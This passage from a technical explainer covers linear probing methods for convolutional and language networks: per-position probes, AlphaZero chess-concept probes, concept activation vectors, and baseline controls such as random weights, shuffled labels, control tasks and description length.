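| Do certain channels fire at the same positions, as in a texture? | Covariance, after reducing the channels | Not linear in the feature map, and large |
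| Can a trained readout find the property at all? | Attention pooling | Neither linear nor convex |
| Does the property depend on exact position? | Flattening | Very large, and must learn every position separately |

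## Probing for concepts and at single positions

A researcher can keep a probe small without shrinking the feature map by fitting one linear classifier and applying it separately at every position. This works for properties of a particular location, such as whether a patch of a photograph shows grass. Flattened or pooled probes are better for properties of the whole image. Researchers have used both approaches to look for human concepts, such as stripes or threats in chess, in convolutional networks.

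### One classifier for every position

Write h(p, c) for the value of channel c at position p, as before. The score of class y at position p is

s_y(p) = Σ_c V_y(c) × h(p, c) + b_y.

The weights V_y(c) are the same at every position, so this probe is a 1×1 convolution with one output channel per class. It has one weight for each pair of channel and class, regardless of the map's size, so with 32 channels and 5 classes it has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A 3×3 version also uses the eight surrounding positions and has 9 × 160 = 1,440 weights.

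Averaging s_y(p) over all positions gives the score of a GAP probe with the same weights. A GAP probe has one label per image, while a position probe has one per position. On stage 3 of ResNet-50, for example, each image supplies 196 labeled examples for a position probe.

Board games suit this method because each square of the board can correspond to one position of the map. Segmentation datasets also suit it because they give a class for every pixel, but the researcher must first downsample the labels to the size of the map. One position of stage 4 corresponds to 32×32 pixels, an area that often contains several classes, so the researcher needs a rule for choosing one, such as taking the most common. If labels exist only for whole images, a position probe is a poor choice, because every patch of sky in a dog photograph would be labeled as a dog.

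Accuracy can be misleading when most positions have the same label. If 95 percent of positions are background, a probe that always predicts background is 95 percent accurate. The macro F1 score corrects for this by giving each class equal weight. It takes the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's predictions of a class that are correct) and recall (the share of the class's positions that the probe finds) for each class, then averages these scores. If there is one object class besides background, this probe's macro F1 is only 0.49.

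Comparing 1×1 and 3×3 probes helps show where a network stores a property. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The 3×3 probe scored barely higher than the 1×1 probe on the network's activations, but much higher on the raw board. The network therefore seems to store information about each square at the matching position.

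*Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) reports a different result for FloWM, a model that predicts videos of blocks sliding around a room. FloWM keeps a top-down map of the room with 33×33 cells and 1,280 features per cell. One probe scored each cell from its own features, using the same linear function with 1,282 parameters for every cell. The other was a convolutional network with 7.06 million parameters that read the whole map. For blocks in the camera's view, the linear probe found the correct cell 95.7 percent of the time and the convolutional probe 96.5 percent. For blocks out of view, the linear probe's accuracy was 66.1 percent and the convolutional probe's was 88.6 percent.

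About a quarter of the larger probe's correct answers for hidden blocks therefore depended on neighboring cells or on a nonlinear combination of features. McMillen and Yilmaz acknowledge that their comparison can't distinguish these two explanations. A linear 3×3 probe could help, because any gain over the single-cell probe would have to come from the neighboring cells.

### Positions from the same image

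A position probe has many more examples than there are images, but the examples aren't independent. If the errors at any two positions of an image have a correlation of ρ, then n images with P positions each are worth only about

nP / (1 + (P − 1)ρ)

independent examples. With 1,000 test images, 49 positions and ρ = 0.5, that is 1,960 examples instead of 49,000. The standard error of an 80 percent accuracy is then 0.9 points, five times what the raw count suggests. The 3,136 positions of stage 1 would raise the effective number only to about 2,000. In practice the correlation falls with distance, so the formula gives only a rough estimate.

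All positions from one image should go into the same set. Neighboring positions in stage 1 share most of their receptive fields, so splitting positions at random would put near-copies of the training examples in the test set. Confidence intervals should also treat the image as the unit. A bootstrap does this by repeatedly drawing whole images with replacement and recalculating the score each time. McMillen and Yilmaz resampled whole videos in the same way.

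### Limits set by the receptive field

In stage 1 of ResNet-50, the receptive field of a position is 35×35 pixels. A patch of white wall that size can look the same in a kitchen and an office, so no probe at that position, linear or nonlinear, could identify the room. A probe on an early layer may therefore score low just because the receptive field is too small to determine the label.

In late layers, large receptive fields can make a high score misleading. Each position in stage 4 can depend on the whole image, so a probe might label a patch "boat" because the photograph has water elsewhere.

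Activations at a single position can depend on input outside the receptive field of the convolutions. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a network that feeds the mean and maximum of its activations back into the next step, so the activations at every position can depend on the whole board.

### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and the expected result of the game. A tree search uses both outputs to choose moves. Since the network never trained on human labels, any match between its features and human concepts can't come from such labels.

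*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) probed AlphaZero's network at many points during its training. The input is an 8×8×119 map that encodes the current position and the previous seven. Each of the 20 residual blocks outputs an 8×8×256 map, which has 16,384 activations. The probes read these outputs as flattened vectors, with one label for the whole board.

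McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose evaluation function has hand-written terms for material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

Each probe was trained on up to 100,000 positions, sampled from 100,000 human games after duplicates were removed. Probes for numerical concepts had 30,000 more positions for validation and 30,000 for testing. For yes-or-no concepts, balancing the classes left at least 50,363 training positions. The positions stayed the same throughout AlphaZero's training, so changes in its style of play couldn't affect the scores. The split was by position rather than by game, so a test position could come from the same game as a training position. This probably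 matters little, because each game supplied only about one training position on average.

For a numerical concept with value c, the probe minimizes

average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ × (Σ|wᵢ| + |b|),

where z is the list of 16,384 activations. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues passed w · z + b through the logistic function but kept the squared error. That loss isn't convex, unlike cross-entropy. They chose λ on validation data from just three values for numerical concepts (0.003, 0.006 and 0.01) and two for yes-or-no concepts (0.01 and 0.1). The best value may well have been outside these ranges.

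The score for a numerical concept is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean. For a yes-or-no concept it is 2 × accuracy − 1, so guessing also gives 0. McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each combination of concept, block and saved version of the network, which gave each concept a grid of scores by depth and training time. They also fitted control probes on the raw board and on random targets.

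### Which concepts were decodable

From 64,000 training steps onward, probes on the activations after 10 blocks predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75. The probe score for this evaluation was very low early in training, rose substantially after 16,000 steps and leveled off at 128,000 of the million steps. Scores for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results.

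Scores for checks, queen captures and threats rose over the first several blocks. The score for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move rose through the whole network. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network, and not only the search, calculates at least one move ahead.

Scores for threats, material and material imbalance peaked at an early block in well-trained networks and then fell sharply. The later blocks may discard this information once they have used it, or they may encode it nonlinearly. A linear probe can't distinguish these explanations. Probing only the last block would have missed how decodable these concepts were in earlier blocks.

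McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05 percent of test positions where the probe at block 10 was furthest off in predicting Stockfish's evaluation. In 12 of them the probe's prediction was more favorable to White than Stockfish's evaluation, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search follows exchanges to the end before evaluating. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. This was the first combination of concept, block and training step they examined, so they hadn't selected it for its result.

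### What an AlphaZero score can't settle

An L1 penalty works badly for things that can appear in many places, on a chessboard as in photographs. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a channel that is active at the square of the opponent's queen whenever she can be captured. The penalty might keep only the weights for squares where this happens often.

With their loss for numerical concepts, the effect can be large. Suppose the channel is 1 at the queen's square if a capture is possible and 0 everywhere else. Captures are possible in half of all positions and equally likely on all 64 squares, so the channel is 1 at any given square in 1/128 of positions. As long as the weights are above zero, the prediction that minimizes the loss for a position with a capture falls short of 1 by λ / (2 × 1/128) = 64λ. Although the channel encodes the concept perfectly, r² is 0.85 with λ = 0.003, 0.42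 with λ = 0.006, and 0 with λ = 0.01, where all the weights are zero.

If the probe received the channel's sum over the board as a single feature, r² would be above 0.999 in all three cases. AlphaZero's real activations can reach 15, which would allow smaller weights and reduce the damage.

The penalty probably also explains why the difference between the players' piece counts became decodable only after training, even though each count was decodable at every layer and from the raw board. Without a penalty, a linear probe could compute the difference exactly from the raw board, because it is a weighted sum of the inputs. But this requires weights for both players' pieces, which raises the penalty, and those weights reduce the squared error by less because the difference is usually small in real games.

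Stockfish's threat score depends on both which threats exist and how much each is worth, so a probe for it could also score low if the network computes the same threats but values them differently. The receptive field matters too, because each 3×3 convolution carries information only one square further. Activations at one corner of the board can't depend on a bishop in the opposite corner until the seventh convolution, so probe scores for threats may rise with depth partly because more distant pieces come into range.

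A high score can come from a confounder, a different property that tends to occur with the concept. Testing on held-out positions doesn't rule this out, because the confounder is usually present there as well. McGrath and colleagues say that intervening could help, but that chess concepts are hard to change one at a time.

Artificial images can avoid some of these problems, because the researcher controls what varies and knows the correct label. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained networks with eight convolutional encoders to predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of mice. They then used linear probes to classify the orientation of striped patterns into eight classes. Two of the networks predicted the neurons' activity about equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, but their probes classified orientation with 77.6 and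 61.4 percent accuracy. On a contrast detection task, the two networks scored almost identically. Networks that do equally well at the task they were trained on can therefore differ in how well a linear probe can decode a concept from them.

### Concept activation vectors

Most probing studies use only a probe's score, but its weights can be useful too. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained linear classifiers to separate a layer's activations for images of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations for random images. They call each classifier's weight vector a concept activation vector (CAV). It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups, so it points in the direction in which the classifier's output for the concept rises fastest. In one experiment they collected only 30 images per concept.

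The direction can then be used to measure how a network's output responds to the concept. If f_k(z) is the score the network gives class k when a layer's activations are z, and v is the CAV scaled to length one, the sensitivity is

S = ∇f_k(z) · v.

This is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move in the direction of v. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. Even a random set of images produces a CAV, so Kim and colleagues typically train each concept's CAV 500 times, against different random images. They reject the concept if its TCAV scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

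A concept can be equally decodable at several layers and still have different TCAV scores. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found that probes for stripes were more than 96 percent accurate at every layer they tested in a ResNet-50. But stripes appeared to make the classes tiger and leopard more likely when TCAV was applied at a late layer, and appeared to have no effect when it was applied at earlier layers. They recommend computing CAVs at several layers.

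A CAV also doesn't always point in the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose one feature equals the concept plus some noise, and a second feature equals the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the concept exactly, so the classifier learns weights proportional to (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first feature, so its direction is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the CAV.

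*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the Pattern-CAV as an alternative for this problem. For a yes-or-no concept, it is the mean activation of the images with the concept minus the mean activation of those without it. In the example, this gives the correct direction if the noise is unrelated to the concept. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that an ordinary CAV depends on which random images the researcher draws and on randomness in training the classifier.

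### Flattened and pooled concept vectors

Kim and colleagues flatten convolutional layers, so a CAV has a separate weight for every channel at every position and can encode where a concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues check for this by reshaping the CAV into a map and computing the norm of the channel weights at each position. When they trained CAVs on images with the concept on one side, the weights were concentrated on that side. A map that is far from uniform is a warning sign for a concept that should be recognizable anywhere.

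A pooled CAV has one weight per channel, so this map is uniform by design. For a Pattern-CAV, pooling the activations first gives the same result as pooling the finished vector, because both steps are averages. The results generally differ for a classifier, because requiring equal weights across positions during fitting can change the boundary.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, compared the two versions on the first block of stage 4 in ResNet-50. For each of 148 kinds of objects, they trained probes on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. With 100,352 features and 100 images, the flattened probes separated every training set perfectly, as Cover's theorem would suggest. Because these probes had no penalty, the direction of the CAV depended on the optimizer.

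They also trained CAVs on object masks, fitting the score at each position to whether the object was there. With equal weights across positions, this is a 1×1 probe. The table gives accuracies in percent, and chance is 50%. For the last two columns, they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that didn't contain the object.

| Method | Flattened | Pooled | Flattened, new backgrounds | Pooled, new backgrounds |
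|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9 | 84.8 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| Pattern-CAV | 80.4 | 82.3 | 53.5 | 53.9 |
| Object masks | 63.3 | 72.8 | 59.0 | 60.7 |

The pooled version did better in every comparison, although it had 49 times fewer weights. Changing the backgrounds reduced the classifiers' accuracy to near chance, which suggests that they relied heavily on context. Part of the drop may have occurred because pasting objects onto random backgrounds produces unnatural images, which the network itself might process poorly. The CAVs trained on masks had the lowest ordinary accuracy but were the most robust to changes in background.

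Pooling didn't remove every effect of position. CAVs for buildings often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps as a sign of sky, and the pooled versions still did, though much less. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that padding causes the remaining response.

### When a confounder passes for the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tested whether a probe could detect an object without training on images of it. For horses, for example, they trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 images without horses that it wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without horses. Averaged over the 148 objects, the probes trained on false positives detected the real object with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probes. The two CAVs for an object had an average cosine similarity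 of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for sinks and toilets.

The 74 percent accuracy shows that a probe can score well without any examples of its concept, but not that the ordinary probes learned only context. The second probes were trained on images that the ordinary probes had misclassified, so some similarity between the CAVs was inevitable. Those images could also share real features with the object, as a photograph of a cow shares legs and fur with one of a horse.

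Nicolson and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by generating images of simple shapes and training a network on them. In one dataset, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. The class "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and shape, yet its TCAV score for red was high. The network recognized all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever their color, so it probably didn't rely on red. The CAV for red pointed partly in the direction for triangles.

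## Controls that show what a probe score is worth

A probe score means little without a control to compare it with. A probe on AlexNet with random weights reaches 17 percent accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which is far above chance, so an above-chance score is not by itself evidence that the network has learned anything. A control repeats the probe with one part of the setup replaced, such as the network's weights, the activations or the labels. The difference between the two scores shows how much that part mattered.

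### Random weights

The random-weights baseline fits the same probe to an untrained network with the same architecture. In Alain and Bengio's MNIST network, untrained layers cut the probe's test error from 8 to 2 percent, so 98 percent accuracy at a late layer is not evidence that training helped.

Zhang and colleagues ran this baseline on AlexNet, using about 9,000 features per layer. The table gives accuracies in percent.

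| AlexNet weights | Probe labels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ImageNet | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| Random | Places | 15.7 | 20.3 | 19.8 | 19.1 | 17.5 |
| Trained to reconstruct images | ImageNet | 12.9 | 20.1 | 18.5 | 15.1 | 11.5 |

Training on the ImageNet classes raises probe accuracy above that of an untrained network by only 7.7 points at layer 1 but by 36.4 at layer 5. Training the network to reconstruct its input adds at most 3 points, and it lowers accuracy at layers 4 and 5. Its 11.5 percent at layer 5 would look like a modest success without the untrained network for comparison.

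Random filters help because of the ReLU. Suppose one image is gray, with every pixel equal to 1, and another is striped, with columns that alternate between 0 and 2. A filter with random weights w₁ and w₂ on two neighboring pixels gives w₁ + w₂ everywhere on the gray image and alternates between 2w₁ and 2w₂ on the stripes. The average is w₁ + w₂ for both, so a GAP probe can't distinguish them. After a ReLU, the averages are ReLU(w₁ + w₂) for gray and ReLU(w₁) + ReLU(w₂) for stripes. These differ whenever the two weights have opposite signs, as they do in half of all random filters, so those filters work as crude texture detectors.

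General theorems also show that random layers can make classes linearly separable. One step of the proof in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) adds up the outputs of the units that the ReLU sets to zero for every point of one class. If the sum is positive for every point of the other class, a threshold separates the two. *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (2022) shows that, for data of fixed dimension, the number of random units needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. These results explain why random layers help, but they don't predict AlexNet's scores. Probe scores on its random layers fall after layer 2, probably because each layer loses part of its input and hasn't been trained to keep the part that separates the classes.

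The batch normalization layers in an untrained ResNet-50 hold placeholder statistics, so it's best to re-estimate them on training images, as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* does. Repeating the probe with several random initializations shows how much the baseline varies.

If the trained network beats the random baseline, architecture alone can't explain its score. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because trained and random weights differ in many ways at once. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability* measures how well a linear decoder can reconstruct a convolution's input from its output. In ResNet-50, training lowered the average R² by only 0.003. But giving random layers the trained weights' singular vectors (the directions in which they stretch the input) raised R² by 0.035, while giving them the trained singular values (the amounts of stretching) lowered it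 by 0.021. A small gap can therefore result from larger effects that cancel out. Random layers preserved their input better than trained ones in 10 of 13 networks, so for a low-level property such as brightness, the random baseline may well beat the trained network.

### Networks trained on wrong labels

Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, trained Inception v3 on photographs of textures in 47 categories, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. A network can only memorize random labels. They then used linear regression to predict 17 measures of color and texture, such as the share of cyan pixels, from intermediate activations. For nine of the measures, including cyan and blue, the scores of the two networks didn't differ significantly. For seven others, including orange and contrast, the network trained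 on random labels scored markedly lower.

Comparing a network trained on the correct labels with one trained on random labels separates the effect of learning the right classes from the effect of merely training on the images. If a probe for cyan scores the same on both networks, its score is no evidence that correct classification requires cyan. An early layer may simply preserve color from its input, so the scores also don't establish Graziani and colleagues' conclusion that color and texture help a network memorize random labels.

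The effect of wrong labels can depend on depth. In a fully connected network for MNIST, Graziani and colleagues found that corrupting the labels didn't affect how well the first layer predicted a digit's area, but made the deeper layers progressively worse at predicting it.

The random-weights baseline is an example of a failed control. Its mean squared error in predicting the share of cyan pixels was 200,000, compared with 0.07 for the correctly trained network. The share lies between 0 and 1, so always predicting the average would give an error below 1. The regression evidently broke down, perhaps because it lacked feature scaling or a regularization penalty, so the result isn't evidence that random layers lose color information.

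### Raw input

The raw-input baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the image's pixels. If it scores as well as a probe trained on a layer, the network's processing up to that layer hasn't made the property easier to decode. The AlphaZero and Sokoban studies include this control, with the probe trained on the raw board.

A baseline probe trained on pixels should get about as many features as the probe trained on the layer. Alain and Bengio applied global average pooling (GAP) to ResNet-50's input as well as its layers. This reduced each input image to its average red, green and blue values, so the baseline was very weak, and the probe misclassified 99 percent of images. To match 9,000 features, a researcher can shrink the photograph to 55×55 pixels, which gives 9,075 values across the three color channels. For the 2,048 channel averages of stage 4, 26×26 pixels give 2,028 values.

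Beating the pixels doesn't show that training helped, since random layers can beat them too.

A simple summary of the input, such as a color histogram for indoor scenes, can be a more revealing baseline than the pixels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) used a similar baseline for BERT, a language model that encodes each word in its context. The baseline was fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT in only five of 11 languages, so most of the information came from the word alone.

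### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels among the training images breaks every link between activations and labels but keeps the class frequencies. The probe's training accuracy on shuffled labels measures how well it can memorize. If there are more features than images, Cover's theorem implies the probe can usually reach 100 percent.

Alain and Bengio warn that if a probe can fit random labels, its measurements would be "entirely meaningless". This is true of its training accuracy, but not of its accuracy on held-out data.

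With shuffled labels, a probe's held-out accuracy should be at chance. A consistently higher score points to a mistake, such as choosing the penalty on the test images. Repeated shuffles also give a significance test. If k of m shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, then p = (k + 1)/(m + 1). The smallest possible p-value is about 0.09 with ten shuffles and 0.01 with 99.

Shuffling individual labels is too crude a control for a probe that classifies every position, because it also destroys regularities such as sky being at the top. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies networks that process sequences, moves the whole set of labels from one sequence to another. The equivalent for images is to swap whole label maps between photographs. Any accuracy above chance then comes from where things usually appear in a photograph.

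Beating chance is a weak test of a probe. Lee and colleagues' survey of linear representations reports that Reizinger and colleagues used linear decoders to predict attributes such as object size from ResNet-50's second-to-last layer significantly better than chance. But a linear probe on AlexNet with random weights would also easily beat chance on the ImageNet classes.

### Control tasks and selectivity

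Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised random labels that a probe can predict on held-out data, but only by memorizing. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. The activations can help a probe recognize the word, but the probe has to memorize which tag goes with it. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

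selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Activations | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The hidden layer improves part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6, so it mostly makes the probe better at memorizing. ELMo's second layer beats the untrained layer by only 0.3 points in accuracy but by 10.8 in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained layer rely more on recognizing individual words.

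*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting control tasks but describes them only as random labels for inputs. This leaves out that the same words appear in both the training and held-out data. Without that repetition, held-out accuracy on the control task would be at chance.

An image version of the control task assigns random labels to classes, because individual photographs don't repeat the way words do. Suppose the real task is to tell whether a photograph shows an animal, and the dataset contains 300 animal classes and 300 other classes from ImageNet. The control task labels 300 of these 600 classes "yes", chosen at random, and the rest "no". Every class has both training and test images, so a probe can solve the control task by telling the classes apart and memorizing their labels.

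Low selectivity is harder to interpret for images than for words, because a word's identity is part of the input, whereas ResNet-50 had to learn to tell image classes apart. Stage 4 has 2,048 channel averages, so a hyperplane can separate almost any division of the 600 class means into two groups. A high control score may therefore show only that the layer distinguishes the classes well. To check whether the layer also encodes animals as a group, the researcher can test the probe on classes left out of its training, since a general animal feature can carry over to new classes and random labels can't.

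When a probe classifies every position, a control can assign random labels by location instead of by word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives each position in a language model's chain of reasoning one fixed random label. A second control shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position. On a feature map, the first control would show how well a probe can exploit location, and the second would show whether it can distinguish examples at the same location.

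Pimentel and colleagues point out that a lookup table with no learned weights is the ideal solution to a control task, so choosing probes by selectivity favors those that memorize badly. They see no reason to penalize memorization, since memorizing words is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74 percent accuracy on a control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels prevent the activations from helping with the control task.

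*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representation are equivalent controls for estimating mutual information. Both are still worth running for ordinary accuracies, as the ELMo results show.

### Simple or powerful probes

The main argument for simple probes is that a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang note that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a complex enough mapping can make even a randomly initialized network appear to implement a chosen algorithm.

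Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most accurate probe available. A probe's expected cross-entropy on new data is

H_q(y | h) = H(y | h) + KL,

where KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. It follows that

I(h; y) ≥ H(y) − H_q(y | h).

A better probe raises this lower bound, but no probe can raise it above the true value. A weak probe can miss information that is there. Pimentel and colleagues therefore see no difference between learning a task from the activations and finding the information in them.

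The argument is correct, but mutual information is a poor way to compare layers, as explained in the first section. Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove that if no two inputs give the same activations, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. A perfect probe would then measure a property of the language rather than of BERT.

Real probes also extract less information than an ideal probe would. For Turkish, the best probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, compared with 0.23 bits for fastText, although BERT's activations can't contain less information about it than fastText's embeddings. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future work should define ease of extraction more rigorously.

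Recent studies often try both linear and nonlinear probes. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability*, nonlinear decoders recovered more than linear ones from layers that compress their input. But in 18 of 20 cases, switching from the linear decoder to the largest one didn't change whether trained or random weights did better. In *Refit the Probe*, adding a hidden layer to the probe changed the reported scores by −5.5 to +4.8 points but didn't change the conclusion. Comparisons therefore seem less sensitive to the choice of probe than the scores themselves are.

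The right probe depends on the claim. A linear probe can support the claim that a property is linearly decodable, even if a nonlinear probe is more accurate. Arguing that the information is absent requires the strongest probe available, and even that probe's failure to decode it would only suggest absence.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort it takes to extract labels from activations, as well as how accurately it can be done. The description length is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit all of a dataset's labels to a receiver who has only the activations.

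In the online version, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, using log₂ K bits each for K classes. The sender and receiver then train identical probes on those labels and use them to encode and decode the next block, where each label takes −log₂ p bits and p is the probability the probe gave to the correct class. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until none are left. A layer gets a short code if its probe becomes accurate after training on few labels.

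In an invented example, the labels of 8,000 images in ten classes are sent in blocks that end at images 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. The first block takes 3,322 bits for any layer.

| Layer | Bits per image, block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 7,522 |
| B | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 10,622 |

Both probes end with the same loss, but layer B's code is 41 percent longer because its probe needed more examples.

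On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored higher on the control task (96.3 percent) than on real parts of speech (93.7 percent). But the description length, measured with an online code, was 302 kilobits for the control task and 173 for the real one. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

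Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, which includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Its results agreed with those of the online code for ELMo, but they mention earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which the variational code compressed far worse. The online code therefore seems the safer choice for images, and it needs only ordinary probes fitted to growing subsets of the data. Its length still depends on the type of probe, and it may be longer for a layer with more features simply because that layer's probe needs more images.

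### Usable information

Xu and colleagues define usable information for a fixed family of predictors, so the type of probe is part of what is measured. A linear and a nonlinear probe can therefore give different results without either being wrong. The definition doesn't determine which family to choose.

Restricting the family also makes estimation easier. For linear regression with bounded inputs, outputs and weights, Xu and colleagues derive an error bound that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples.

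*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures what a predictor can use beyond what some other variable provides. Conditioning on the pixels gives a more precise raw-input baseline. The researcher fits one probe to the pixels and another to the pixels and activations together. The drop in held-out loss from the first probe to the second is the usable information that the layer adds.

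### Reading the controls together

The scores below are invented. They show the accuracy of GAP probes at classifying whether a photograph contains an animal, using the 600 ImageNet classes described above and 10,000 test images. Chance is 50 percent, and shuffled labels give 50 percent at every stage. The last column gives accuracy on classes left out of the probes' training.

| ResNet-50 stage | Trained network | Random weights | Pixels, same number of features | Control task | New classes |
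|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 67 | 62 | 53 | 67 |
| 2 | 77 | 68 | 63 | 57 | 74 |
| 3 | 90 | 67 | 63 | 70 | 84 |
| 4 | 97 | 65 | 64 | 91 | 92 |

At stage 1, the probe on the trained network scores 18 points above chance but only one point above the probe on random weights. The standard error of that one-point difference is about 0.7 points, so it is not good evidence that training has made animals easier to decode. At stage 2, the lead over random weights is nine points, which is too large to be noise.

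From stage 3 to stage 4, accuracy rises by seven points while selectivity falls from 20 to 6. The score on new classes also rises, from 84 to 92 percent, so the stage 4 probe has learned more than a list of classes, even though selectivity alone would favor stage 3 for animals. A stricter test would leave a whole group, such as all birds, out of training, because a new dog breed closely resembles the breeds in the training set.

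None of these controls rules out a confounder such as grass if most of the animals were photographed outdoors. Testing the probe on animals indoors and on empty lawns would show whether it relies on the grass.

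## Reading probe accuracy across the depth of a network

Fitting the same kind of probe at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. When researchers probe an image classifier for the classes it was trained to predict, the curve usually rises all the way to the output. There are many exceptions, and a flat stretch or a drop can come from the network, the labels or the probe.

### The rise in ResNet-50

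Alain and Bengio fitted a GAP probe for the 1,000 ImageNet classes after each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks.

| Stage | Channels | Validation error after each block (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 94, 89, 88 |
| 2 | 512 | 87, 82, 79, 76 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 77, 69, 67, 62, 57, 51 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 41, 39, 31 |

The error falls at every step but one, and Alain and Bengio call the relationship "almost perfectly monotonic". The exception is a rise from 76 to 77 percent, but these figures are rounded, so the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to two points.

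The training objective doesn't require this pattern, because the loss depends only on the network's output. Alain and Bengio describe linear separability in earlier layers as a by-product. A network could even destroy it and restore it later. Suppose the input is two pixels, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label is the first pixel. A linear probe on the pixels is always right. Suppose a later layer has two units, u, which is 1 if exactly one pixel is 1 and 0 otherwise, and v, which equals the second pixel. The label is then 1 exactly when u and v differ. As in the two-pixel network from the first section, a linear probe can't decode the label until two more ReLU units process these values. Probe accuracy would fall and then recover, even though the network lost no information.

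Measuring gains in percentage points can also mislead readers about where the improvement happens. From the first block to the last, accuracy rises 26 points in stage 3 (from 23 to 49 percent) and only 6 points in stage 1 (from 6 to 12 percent), but it roughly doubles in both. Held-out cross-entropy is worth plotting as well, because it measures usable information in bits.

### How much comes from extra channels

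The number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048, so the last GAP probe has eight times as many inputs as the first. But the number of channels is constant within each stage, and the error still falls by 6, 11, 26 and 10 points within the four stages, or 53 of the total 63 points. At the three steps where the channels double, the error changes by −1, +1 and −10 points. The immediate effect of doubling the channels is therefore at most about 10 points, and some of that must come from the processing in the same block.

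This doesn't rule out a delayed effect, since extra channels might become useful only after several blocks have filled them with new features. Probes of equal size provide a second check. Goyal and colleagues used about 9,000 features at every stage and measured a rise in accuracy from 33.3 percent after stage 1 to 75.5 percent after stage 4. This 42-point rise compares with 57 points for the GAP probes, so most of the rise remains when the probe's input doesn't grow. The other 15 points could come from the channels, the pooling or differences between the two groups' networks.

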